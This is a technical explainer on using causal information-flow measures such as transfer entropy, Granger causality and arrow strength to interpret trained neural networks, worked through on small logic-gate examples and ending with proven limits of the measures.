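# Causal information-flow measures as explanations of trained neural networks

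## The question and the concepts it rests on

Causal information-flow measures are statistics that estimate how much one part of a system informs or influences another. Neuroscientists use them on recordings of brain activity, where most of the wiring can't be observed. Transfer entropy, one of the best known, is the information that a source's past provides about a target's next state, beyond what the target's own past provides.

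A trained neural network is an odd place to apply such a measure, because all of its wiring is visible. Anyone who holds the model can read every weight (a learned number that sets how strongly one unit feeds another) and record every activation (the number that a unit outputs for a given input). But these numbers alone do not give an account of what the network computes. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this "something of a paradox". Deep learning models are closed, deterministic systems with fully known causal links, so one can explain any output by tracing the arithmetic. That explanation still doesn't tell people what they wanted to know, such as whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

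Much of the difficulty in explaining a trained network comes from its size. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, each neuron in an ordinary dense network connects to thousands of others, so an accurate wiring diagram shows nearly everything feeding into nearly everything else. A measure of directed information could simplify the diagram by assigning each connection a number, with large numbers marking the routes that matter. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) motivate their measure similarly in *Quantifying Causal Influences*. They argue that the causal graph, together with the rule for how each variable responds to its causes, gives a complete causal description, but that one still needs an objective way to tell weak arrows from strong ones.

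Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, give an example of how a map of information flows could decide between two accounts of a computation. If people use their knowledge of how to handle a tool when they recognise one by sight, information about the tool's identity should reach the motor cortex before the object-recognition area combines it with visual information, rather than afterwards. Venkatesh and colleagues wrote mainly for neuroscientists, but they count artificial networks among the systems their theory covers, and suggest that a map could identify the paths that carry information distinguishing two classes of input.

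In October 2026, researchers disagreed about how unreadable neural networks are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated, as a working hypothesis, that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people so far understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because knowing each unit's job does not establish which of its thousands of incoming connections matter for a given answer. Flow measures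 address this second question.

### What varies in a network, and what its parts are

Information theory requires probabilities, but a trained network's weights are fixed, so the same input always produces the same activations. (A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, but only after the network has computed their probabilities.) For a given input $x$, the activation of unit $i$ is a single number, $a_i = f_i(x)$, with no uncertainty. Uncertainty arises only when an analyst draws $x$ from a collection of inputs, across which $a_i$ varies.

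Every information measurement on a network therefore depends on the set of inputs as well as the network itself. If a unit separates cats from dogs and the network is shown only cats, the unit becomes nearly constant and appears to carry no information, even though the weights haven't changed. Determinism also means that no uncertainty about a unit remains once all the activations that feed it are known. This matters for any measure of how much information a source adds to what other variables already provide.

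A component, in what follows, is any part of a network that the analyst treats as one variable. It can be a single unit or a whole layer, meaning a group of units that all take their input from the stage before. Current language models mostly use the transformer architecture, where the natural components are somewhat different. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the computation of layer $\ell$ as

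$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds. The attention term is a sum over attention heads, which mostly move information between positions in the text, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Because the stream is never reset, an early head's output is in principle available to every later head, so the diagram stays densely connected even when each box is a whole head.

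Researchers look for circuits inside a trained network. A circuit is a small subgraph of components and connections that produces a given behaviour, such as the pair of attention heads that together let a language model learn a pattern from its prompt. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit's connections in words, as "representing information flow or transformation between nodes". Causal information-flow measures would quantify that flow in bits.

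### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a variable, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a constant has 0. Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

Mutual information is the same when $X$ and $Y$ are swapped, so it has no direction. Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid X,Z)$, is the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ once $Z$ is known.

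Suppose $X$ and $Z$ are independent fair bits and a unit $Y$ outputs 1 only when both are 1. Then $Y$ is 1 a quarter of the time, and its entropy $H(Y)$ is 0.811 bits. $Y$ is always 0 when $X$ is 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $X$ is 1. Knowing $X$ therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty about $Y$ on average, so $I(X;Y)$ is 0.311 bits. If $Z$ is already known, $X$ makes no difference half the time, when $Z$ is 0, and provides one bit the other half, when $Y$ equals $X$. So $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is 0.5 bits. Adding this to the 0.311 bits that $Z$ provides alone gives 0.811 bits, which is all of $H(Y)$.

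The table below lists the same two quantities for that unit and for three other arrangements of bits. The last column gives the effect of intervening to change $X$.

| Arrangement | $I(X;Y)$ | $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ | Can changing $X$ change $Y$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ is 1 only if $X$ and $Z$ are both 1 | 0.311 | 0.5 | Yes |
| $Y$ is 1 only if $X$ and $Z$ differ | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| $X$ copies $Z$, and $Y$ copies $X$ | 1 | 0 | Yes |
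| $X$ copies $Z$, and $Y$ copies $Z$ | 1 | 0 | No |

The unit that detects a difference (the "exclusive or", XOR) is the standard example of synergy, information that several variables carry jointly and none carries alone. Neither $X$ nor $Z$ alone helps to guess $Y$, but together they determine it. In redundancy, two variables carry the same information, as $X$ and $Z$ do in both copying arrangements. Conditioning on $Z$ reveals synergy but removes any information that $X$ shares with $Z$. Janzing and colleagues point out that this happens even where $X$ has a strong causal effect on $Y$.

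In the last arrangement $Z$ is a common cause. For example, two units in the same layer might both read one input pixel and have no connection with each other. Each then gives a full bit of information about the other, even though neither influences the other. Unconnected units will routinely share information in this way, because all the units of a network are downstream of the same input.

The two copying arrangements are wired differently but also have identical figures. No statistic computed from recordings of these three variables could distinguish them, because in both arrangements the three bits are always equal, all 0 half the time and all 1 the other half.

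### Observing and intervening

A causal graph writes the wiring down. It has an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ if forcing $X$ to a new value changes the distribution of $Y$ while every other variable stays fixed. The arrows never form a loop, and the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable given its parents, the variables with arrows into it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_j P(x_j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j).$$

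The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation $do(X=x)$ means forcing $X$ to take the value $x$. To compute the effect, one removes the factor for $X$, fixes $X$ at $x$ and leaves the other factors unchanged. Observing and forcing can give different answers. In the example with the common cause $Z$, $P(Y=1\mid X=1)$ is 1, because observing $X=1$ implies that $Z$ is 1. But $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$ is ½, because forcing $X$ doesn't change $Z$. When $Y$ copies $X$, both probabilities are 1.

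Forcing a variable to different values can also miss its influence. If $Y = X \oplus Z$ and $Z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then $Y$ equals 1 half the time whether we set $X$ to 0 or to 1 when we average over $Z$. We see the influence of $X$ only if we hold $Z$ fixed, which in a network means comparing results for each input before averaging.

A passive measure uses only activations recorded from the unaltered network. An interventional measure uses the effects of setting activations, replacing them or cutting them off from their inputs. Venkatesh and colleagues chose passive measures because interventional ones require the ability to intervene on the system. That is a good reason when studying a human brain, but a weak one for a network on a computer, where an intervention takes a few lines of code and another run. Passive measures can still save runs there, since one batch of recordings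 serves for every pair of components.

If $X$ always equals $Z$ on natural inputs, even unlimited recordings cannot show how $Y$ would respond if they differed. Janzing and colleagues note that such responses cannot be learned from observation even when the causal graph is known. Interpretability researchers face a practical version of this problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but later layers may never use it. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing.

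### Deletion and patching

The simplest way to intervene on a network is to delete a component by setting its activation to zero, then let the rest of the computation run and see how the output changes. If performance collapses, the network was relying on something about that component, but unchanged performance does not show that the component was unused. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about the related technique of erasing a property from the activations, because a redundant copy of the information or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. Zero can also be a value that the component never takes on real inputs, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual state.

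Activation patching avoids the arbitrary zero. It replaces an activation with the value the same component had on another input. The Stanford AI Lab's post works through a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone suspects that an internal state, L3, holds the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 3, 5 the network outputs 9, and L3 should stand for 4; on 4, 5, 6 it outputs 15, and L3 should stand for 9. Now run the first input again, but with L3's activation copied over from the second run. If the suspicion is right the output will be 9 + 5, which is 14. One such match is a piece of evidence, and a match on every pair of inputs would establish that L3 plays this role. (The theory of causal abstraction extends the check from one state to a whole proposed algorithm.)

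The patch produces 14, the number predicted from the hypothesis in advance. Deleting L3 would have shown only that it matters, while the patch gives evidence about what it holds.

### Four criteria for an explanation

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes that interpretability research has no accepted metrics for whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful. Before claiming that flow measures explain a network, one therefore needs to state what counts as an explanation. Four criteria seem reasonable: a usable explanation predicts the effects of interventions, identifies what information the components carry as well as how much, is small enough to follow, and is stable under reasonable changes of method.

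Prediction comes first because it is the easiest to check. If one connection is strong on the map and another is negligible, cutting the strong one should change the output more. Redundancy complicates the scoring because, when two components carry the same information, a fair test has to remove both.

A map can pass that test without showing what the information is about. Half a bit flowing from one unit to another might concern the shape of an ear or the brightness of the photograph. Venkatesh and colleagues distinguish two uses of "information flow". The first concerns a particular message that the investigator has chosen, and the second concerns influence in the abstract, where it matters only that communication occurs. Transfer entropy and related measures fall under the second use, and Venkatesh and colleagues object that there is no direct way to interpret what such influence is "about".

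Without a limit on the size of the explanation, explaining a network becomes trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states formally that any circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. The complete list of weights likewise predicts the effect of every intervention exactly. Nobody has fixed what the limit should be, but OpenAI's sparse models give some idea. Each of their neurons has only a few dozen connections, and for simple behaviours OpenAI found small circuits that people could understand and that were sufficient to perform the behaviour.

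Stability is difficult to require because maps of the same network can differ for legitimate reasons. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks trained on simple Boolean functions and small enough to list every candidate explanation. It found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Some disagreement between maps may therefore arise because the network really does have more than one explanation. Flow estimates also depend on the analyst's choices, such as which inputs to use and how to bin continuous activations. If two sensible choices rank the connections differently, the ranking reflects those choices more than the network. Maps at different levels of description, such as layers and single units, can differ without either being wrong.

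## How the measures are defined and what they give on a three-unit network

Researchers designed most of these measures for time series, such as prices or brain recordings, in which every variable has a past. The variables in an image classifier that processes one picture at a time have no such past, so the example below adds time steps. A new random input arrives at each step, and each unit passes on its output one step later. Two independent fair bits $X$ and $Z$ feed a unit $Y$, so $Y_{t+1} = f(X_t, Z_t)$, where $f$ is either AND or XOR.

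Two further arrangements use exact copying. In the chain, $X$ copies $Z$ and $Y$ copies $X$. In the twin arrangement, $X$ and another unit $W$ both copy $Z$, and $Y$ copies $W$. $X$ and $W$ always agree, so $X$ predicts $Y$ perfectly even though no connection runs from $X$ to $Y$. Each input is independent of the earlier ones, so $Y$'s earlier outputs never help to predict its next one, which simplifies the arithmetic.

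### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger introduced this measure in 1969. It compares two linear predictions of $Y$'s next value, one from $Y$'s own past and one that also uses the past of $X$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are the errors of the two predictions, the standard formula, as given by Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, is

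$$F_{X\to Y} = \ln\frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon')}.$$

$F$ is zero if $X$'s past doesn't improve the prediction. Adding a third variable's past to both regressions controls for that variable. The method needs little more than a regression, and significance tests are easy because the estimate's large-sample distribution is known when the true value is zero. Barnett and colleagues caution that a positive result is not the same as a physical causal interaction, which only perturbing the system can establish unambiguously.

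For the AND gate, $Y$ has a variance of 0.1875. Predicting $Y$ linearly from $X$ leaves a variance of 0.125, so $F$ is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. If $Z$ is already in the regression, adding $X$ halves the remaining variance and $F$ is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. For XOR, $F$ is zero with or without $Z$, because no weighted sum of two bits predicts whether they differ any better than a constant guess of ½. In the chain, the error falls to zero and $F$ is infinite. Liang (2015), in *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, notes that Granger explicitly excluded deterministic systems, which include a trained network's internal computation.

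### Transfer entropy and directed information

A simple way to give mutual information a direction is to compare one variable's past with another's present. In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, objected that this still mixes information that two systems exchange with information they share through a common history or input. Transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past:

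$$T_{X\to Y} = \sum p\big(y_{t+1}, y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)\log_2\frac{p\big(y_{t+1}\mid y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(y_{t+1}\mid y_t^{(k)}\big)} = I\big(Y_{t+1}; X_t^{(l)}\mid Y_t^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $y_t^{(k)}$ is the last $k$ values of $Y$, and $x_t^{(l)}$ is the last $l$ values of $X$. The analyst must choose both lengths. On the three-unit network $Y$'s past is irrelevant, so transfer entropy from $X$ reduces to the mutual information $I(X;Y)$. That is 0.31 bits for AND, 0 for XOR and 1 bit for the chain. It is also 1 bit for the twins, where $X$ has no effect on $Y$.

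Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated row of chaotic units, each of which took input from its neighbour on one side only. Transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was zero at every coupling strength. At one strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The time-delayed mutual information was then 1 bit, while the transfer entropy was zero. Schreiber considered the zero correct because a repeating system neither produces nor exchanges information.

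Barnett and colleagues proved that for Gaussian variables transfer entropy and Granger causality are the same thing up to a factor of 2. A Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Transfer entropy is the uncertainty about $Y$'s next value without $X$'s past minus the uncertainty with it, so the constants cancel:

$$T_{X\to Y} = \tfrac12\ln\frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon')} = \tfrac12 F_{X\to Y}.$$

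*Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives the answer in bits. The equivalence lets anyone with roughly Gaussian data estimate transfer entropy by regression.

Logic gates are far from Gaussian. Half of $F$, converted to bits, is 0.29 for AND, close to the true 0.31. For XOR it remains 0 even with $Z$ in the regression, although $X$ then provides a full bit. Transfer entropy is not limited to linear effects, but it is harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues warn that estimates made by simply dividing the data into bins often fail to converge to the right value.

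According to Schreiber, transfer entropy between continuous variables, such as activations, approaches a finite value as the bins shrink, unless the coupling is deterministic, in which case it grows without limit. When the analyst considers only one input to a unit with thousands, the others act as noise and largely prevent this growth. But if the analyst conditions on all the others, the remaining input determines the unit's activation exactly, so the estimate depends on how fine the bins are.

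Directed information comes from communication engineering. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, credit its present form to James Massey in 1990, with roots in Hans Marko's work of the 1960s. Massey considered channels with feedback, in which the receiver's output can influence what the sender transmits next. Ordinary mutual information gives the wrong capacity for such channels, as *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) explains, and directed information is the right quantity. It adds up one term per time step:

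$$I(X^n\to Y^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(X^t; Y_t\mid Y^{t-1}),$$

where $X^t$ means all of $X$'s values up to time $t$. Each term is a transfer entropy with unlimited memory, except that it also includes the source's present value. On the three-unit network the total grows at every tick by exactly the transfer entropy. Since it is defined over whole sequences, directed information suits a network that runs for many steps better than a single pass through a stack of layers.

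### Conditioning on other units

Transfer entropy involves only two units at a time, so it can't distinguish a direct connection from a relay or a common source. Jie Sun and Erik Bollt proposed a remedy in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015). Causation entropy conditions on a chosen set of units $S$, which normally includes the target:

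$$C_{X\to Y\mid S} = H(Y_{t+1}\mid S_t) - H(Y_{t+1}\mid S_t, X_t).$$

If $S$ contains only $Y$, causation entropy is the same as transfer entropy, so some researchers call the general version conditional transfer entropy. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) works out both quantities for linear Gaussian processes. On branching trees, transfer entropy without conditioning implies many links that don't exist, and causation entropy avoids them.

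With $Z$ in the conditioning set, causation entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is 0.5 bits for AND and 1 bit for XOR. It is correctly 0 for the twins. It is also 0 for the chain, even though $X$ alone determines $Y$, because $Z$'s past already contains the bit that $X$ holds.

Getting this zero requires conditioning on two ticks of $Z$'s history. $X$ holds the bit that $Z$ had one tick earlier, so conditioning on $Z$'s latest value alone gives 1 bit. Larger conditioning sets also require much more data. Twenty binary units have about a million joint states, and an estimate needs several recordings in each state that matters.

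### M-information flow

None of the formulas so far specifies what the information is about. Venkatesh and colleagues choose a variable $M$, the message, in advance and define what it means for information about $M$ to travel along a connection. Their definition must satisfy one condition, which they name after the game of broken telephone. If at some moment no connection carries information about $M$ and no unit holds any in memory, none can appear later.

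The condition fails under the obvious definition, in which a connection carries information about $M$ if its signal has positive mutual information with $M$. Suppose $M$ is a fair bit, and the network generates a random bit $R$ and sends $M\oplus R$ along one connection and $R$ along another. Each signal on its own is independent of $M$, so neither connection counts as carrying information about $M$. Yet the unit that receives both signals can XOR them to recover $M$.

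Conditioning on one other wire solves this case, since $I(M; M\oplus R\mid R)$ is 1 bit. It fails when the network uses two random bits and sends $M\oplus R_1\oplus R_2$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ along three wires, because any two of these together are independent of $M$.

Conditioning on every other wire handles both cases but fails when wires carry duplicate signals. Suppose two wires carry $M\oplus R$ and two carry $R$. Any three of them determine $M$, so the fourth adds no information about it. All four wires therefore score zero, even though the next unit can recover $M$ from them.

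In each example some set of other wires does reveal the flow, but the right set can be empty, contain one wire or contain several, and including too many hides the effect. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore search over sets. A connection $E$ carries M-information flow at time $t$ if

$$I\big(M; X(E)\mid X(S)\big) > 0 \quad\text{for some set } S \text{ of other connections at time } t,$$

where $X(E)$ is the signal on $E$. Twenty connections give more than half a million possible sets for each one tested, so an exhaustive search is out of the question for a layer with thousands of units.

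Venkatesh and colleagues used this definition to prove that an unbroken path of M-information flow leads from the input to any unit whose output depends on $M$. A drawback is that the wire carrying $R$ also counts as having M-information flow, though the network never computed $R$ from $M$. They accept this because $M\oplus R$ and $R$ have the same statistical relation to the message, so no passive measure could include one without the other. A follow-up, *How else can we define Information Flow*, examines alternative definitions and gives an example for each in which the flow takes an unintuitive path.

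If $M$ is the correct output of the three-unit network, the connection from $X$ to $Y$ carries M-information flow in the AND, XOR and chain arrangements, though detecting it in XOR requires conditioning on $Z$. The twins have no such connection and therefore no flow from $X$ to $Y$. The definition determines only whether a connection carries flow, not how much. The size of a nonzero weight doesn't affect the result, because multiplying a noiseless signal by any nonzero number loses no information.

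### Ay and Polani's information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, which appeared in a journal in 2008, compare the problem with tracking the water in a river. One adds a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and looks for it downstream. The analogy is imperfect, as they point out, because amounts of water add up and amounts of information do not. Their measure takes the formula for conditional mutual information and replaces observed values with forced ones:

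$$I(X\to Y\mid do(S)) = \sum_s p(s)\sum_x p(x\mid do(s))\sum_y p(y\mid do(x,s))\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid do(x,s))}{\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid do(s))\,p(y\mid do(x',s))}.$$

To compute this measure, one forces the units in $S$ to values they normally take and records how $X$ varies. One then forces $X$ to each of those values and measures how much the forced value determines $Y$. If $S$ is empty, the result is the total effect of $X$ on $Y$. This requires either a causal model or the ability to run the interventions.

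With nothing imposed, the flow from $X$ to $Y$ is 0.31 bits for AND, 0 for XOR and 1 bit for the chain. These equal the transfer entropies, because in these arrangements $X$ and $Y$ are related only through $X$'s effect on $Y$. For the twins, forcing $X$ doesn't change $Y$, so the flow is 0, although the transfer entropy is 1 bit. With $Z$ imposed, the flow is 0.5 bits for AND and 1 bit for XOR, but 0 for the chain because fixing $Z$ also fixes $X$.

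In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a diamond-shaped network, two units copy the same random bit and an XOR gate combines the copies, so the gate's output is always 0. A constant output shares no information with anything, so a passive measure of influence on the gate gives zero. But holding one copy at a fixed value lets the original bit determine the output through the other copy, and the information flow is then 1 bit.

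### Arrow strength

Janzing and colleagues adapt the diamond to show a weakness in this measure. In their version, $X$ copies $Z$ and $Y$ is the XOR of the two, so $Y$ is always 0. If $Z$ is not imposed, forcing $X$ to either value makes $Y$ a fair coin toss, so the flow from $X$ to $Y$ is zero. If $Z$ is imposed, $X$ can't vary, so the flow is again zero. Yet the connection from $X$ matters, because without it $Y$ would no longer be 0 for both values of $Z$.

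Their solution is to intervene on the connection and leave the unit alone. One cuts the wire from $X$ to $Y$ and feeds the open end with random values drawn from $X$'s usual distribution, independently of everything else. If $P$ is the joint distribution before the cut and $P_{\text{cut}}$ the one after it, the strength of the arrow when $Y$ has inputs $X$ and $Z$ is

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y} = D(P\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}}) = \sum_{x,y,z}p(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'}p(y\mid x',z)\,p(x')}.$$

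$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from $P$ with a code designed for $P_{\text{cut}}$. Janzing and colleagues describe a vaccine that works less well for older people, who also request it more often. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to distributing the same number of doses at random.

Shuffling $X$'s recorded values is enough to simulate the cut. In a trained network, $Y$ would receive $X$'s activation on another, randomly chosen input, while every other unit that takes input from $X$ would receive $X$'s activation on the current input. This amounts to activation patching on a single connection.

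For the AND gate, the cut makes no difference when $Z$ is 0, since $Y$ is 0 anyway. When $Z$ is 1, the cut makes $Y$ a random bit instead of a copy of $X$, which contributes 1 bit. The strength is the average over the two cases, 0.5 bits. For XOR, the cut makes $Y$ a random bit whatever $Z$ is, so the strength is 1 bit. The same happens in the chain and in the XOR gate with $X$ equal to $Z$.

Janzing and colleagues propose five postulates for a measure of causal strength and show that arrow strength satisfies them all:

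- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows must still be compatible with the data.
- If $X$ causes $Y$ and nothing else connects them, the strength is their mutual information.
- Only two things affect the strength: how $Y$ responds to its direct causes, and how those causes vary together.
- An arrow is at least as strong as the conditional mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ given $Y$'s other direct causes.
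- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

The first postulate rules out the average causal effect, a common measure in medical trials. This is the change in how often $Y$ is 1 when one switches $X$ from 0 to 1. It is zero for XOR, yet removing the arrow would leave a graph that contradicts the data. In the chain, $Z$ is not a direct cause of $Y$, so the second and third postulates require the strength of the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ to equal $I(X;Y)$, which is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues don't insist that every reasonable measure satisfy all five postulates, and say that the right choice of measure may depend on its purpose.

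### Where the numbers disagree

The table gives each measure from $X$ to $Y$, in bits. For M-information flow, $M$ is the network's correct output.

| Measure | AND | XOR | Chain of copies | Twins (no connection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Granger causality | 0.29 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Half of Granger causality, $Z$ in both regressions | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Transfer entropy | 0.31 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
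| Directed information per tick | 0.31 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Causation entropy given $Z$'s past | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M-information flow | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ay–Polani flow, nothing imposed | 0.31 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ay–Polani flow, $Z$ imposed | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrow strength | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only M-information flow and arrow strength indicate all three real connections and no connection between the twins. Both require the network's wiring as an input, which already shows that the twins are unconnected.

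For AND, conditioning on $Z$ raises the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ from 0.31 to 0.5 bits. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, stress that conditioning on $Z$ does not subtract $Z$'s contribution. They split the information that two inputs provide about an output into a part unique to each input, a redundant part and a synergistic part. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is $X$'s unique part plus the redundant part. Conditioning on $Z$ replaces the redundant part with the synergistic part, which is 0.19 bits larger for AND.

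Adding the inputs' separate transfer entropies therefore doesn't always give the output's entropy. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, checked all 16 gates that take two bits and return one. In the eight AND-type gates, the two transfer entropies sum to 0.62 bits, while the output's entropy is 0.81 bits. In XOR and its negation, they sum to 0, while the output's entropy is 1 bit. The sum is correct for the other six gates, which depend on one input or none. Conditioning each transfer entropy on the other input makes the sum too large, at 1 bit for AND (0.5 from each input) and 2 bits for XOR (1 from each).

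The values add up to the correct total if one takes the plain value for $Z$ and the conditional value for $X$, which are 0.31 and 0.5 bits for AND. But this assigns more to $X$ than to $Z$, although the gate is symmetric in its inputs, and $Z$ gets the larger value if the order is reversed. James and colleagues show the same arbitrariness in a unit that feeds back on itself, $Y_{t+1} = X_t\oplus Y_t$. Transfer entropy assigns the whole bit to $X$, only because its definition conditions on $Y$'s past first. A map that labels each connection with one number has to divide joint information among the connections. For XOR, no division is more natural than an equal one, but none of these measures produces it.

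The chain gives zero for a different reason, because conditioning on a cause of $X$ removes the variation that would have revealed $X$'s effect. Transfer entropy can have the same problem because it conditions on the target's own past. Ay and Polani describe two units that copy each other at every step, so each unit's next value equals its own value two steps earlier. Transfer entropy is zero in both directions, although forcing either unit to a new value would change the other.

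Janzing and colleagues let each copy fail with a small probability, so that the wiring can be inferred from the data. By their formulas, if one copy in a hundred fails, transfer entropy is 0.06 bits and arrow strength is 0.92 bits. If one in ten fails, transfer entropy rises to 0.21 bits and arrow strength falls to 0.53 bits. Transfer entropy rises because a less reliable connection makes the target's past a worse substitute for the source.

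Whether a transfer entropy of zero is an error here depends on the question. Schreiber wanted zero for a system that only repeats itself, since nothing new passes between its parts. For Ay and Polani, it contradicts the intuition that a unit that copies another receives information from it. Predicting the effect of cutting a connection in a network is Ay and Polani's kind of question, and a low transfer entropy does not imply that the connection is weak in this sense.

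Arrow strength has its own difficulty with redundancy. Janzing and colleagues consider a unit that takes a majority vote among three or more exact copies of a bit. Each arrow has zero strength, because the remaining copies still decide the vote when any one arrow is cut. The definition extends to sets of arrows by feeding an independent random input to each open end, and the full set has a strength of 1 bit. But the analyst has to know which arrows to cut together.

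## What has been proved about the limits of the measures

A better formula can't remove all of these disagreements. Some arise because a map has to give each connection its own number, and others because recordings don't contain enough information to settle them. In deterministic systems, such as trained networks, the number of bits can also be infinite.

### Influence that several sources share

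Under James and colleagues' strict definition, information flows from $X$ to $Y$ only if $Y$ now contains information whose cause lies solely in $X$'s past.

In James and colleagues' feedback unit, $Y_{t+1} = X_t\oplus Y_t$, transfer entropy accounts for $Y$'s past first and so attributes the whole bit of information about $Y$'s next value to $X$. Accounting for $X$ first would attribute it to $Y$'s past instead. Neither series alone reduces the uncertainty about $Y$'s next value, so they conclude that the bit comes from both together and that transfer entropy overestimates the flow from $X$.

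A large transfer entropy doesn't establish a flow in this strict sense. The opposite error occurs in an XOR gate with two outside inputs, where the transfer entropy from each input is zero although both influence the output.

The criticism also applies to any map made of links between pairs of variables. Any two of the three variables of an XOR gate are independent, so a map of pairwise dependence would show three unconnected points. James and colleagues suggest hypergraphs, in which one link can join three or more nodes. A hypergraph would represent the gate correctly, but a unit with 20 inputs has about a million possible groups of inputs, so its hypergraph could be too large to follow as an explanation.

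Another possible repair keeps one number per connection but counts only each source's unique information. In 2016 James and colleagues noted that there was no widely accepted way to measure it. Part of the difficulty is that, for three sources, mutual information supplies only seven equations for eighteen unknown parts, so other principles have to determine the rest. Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, proved that two reasonable principles conflict when there are three or more sources. The first is that no part may be negative. The second is that, for an observer who already knows some of the sources, recomputing the decomposition from the conditional distributions should give the same result as regrouping the original parts. The counterexample contains a switch, a source that carries no information about the target but determines which of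 two other sources carries it. An attention head does something similar when it selects the positions to copy from.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that a related set of requirements is incompatible, again including the requirement that the parts be non-negative. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) repeats an older example in which the parts don't add up to the total. The sources are two random bits and their XOR, and the target is all three together. The total is 2 bits, but the standard axioms produce three parts of 1 bit each.

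*Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) only splits a single transfer entropy into an intrinsic and a synergistic part. The intrinsic part is roughly the amount of secret key that two parties could share if one observed $X$, the other observed $Y$'s next value, and an eavesdropper knew $Y$'s present value. It can't exceed the plain mutual information between $X$ and $Y$'s next value, which is zero in the feedback example, so the whole bit of transfer entropy counts as synergy. This agrees with James and colleagues, but the bit still can't be assigned to any single connection.

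### Transfer and causal effect as separate quantities

Lizier and Prokopenko had already defended transfer entropy in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008; journal version 2010) by distinguishing predictive transfer from causal effect. Predictive transfer is how much knowing the source helps to predict the target's next state, and causal effect is how much changing the source would change that state. They use transfer entropy to measure the first and Ay and Polani's information flow to measure the second, and consider both useful.

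They compared the two on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Every cell updates by the same fixed rule, based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They chose rule 54, under which most of the row settles into a background that repeats every four steps, and small patterns called gliders travel across it and collide.

Transfer entropy almost vanishes in the automaton's background, because each cell's past already predicts its future, and is high in the gliders, in the direction they move. Causal flow is about equally strong everywhere, because the same rule operates throughout and changing a neighbour would change the cell even in the background. Averaged over the whole automaton, the causal flow from the left-hand neighbour is 0.523 bits, while the transfer entropy from it is 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits if the analyst also conditions on the other neighbour.

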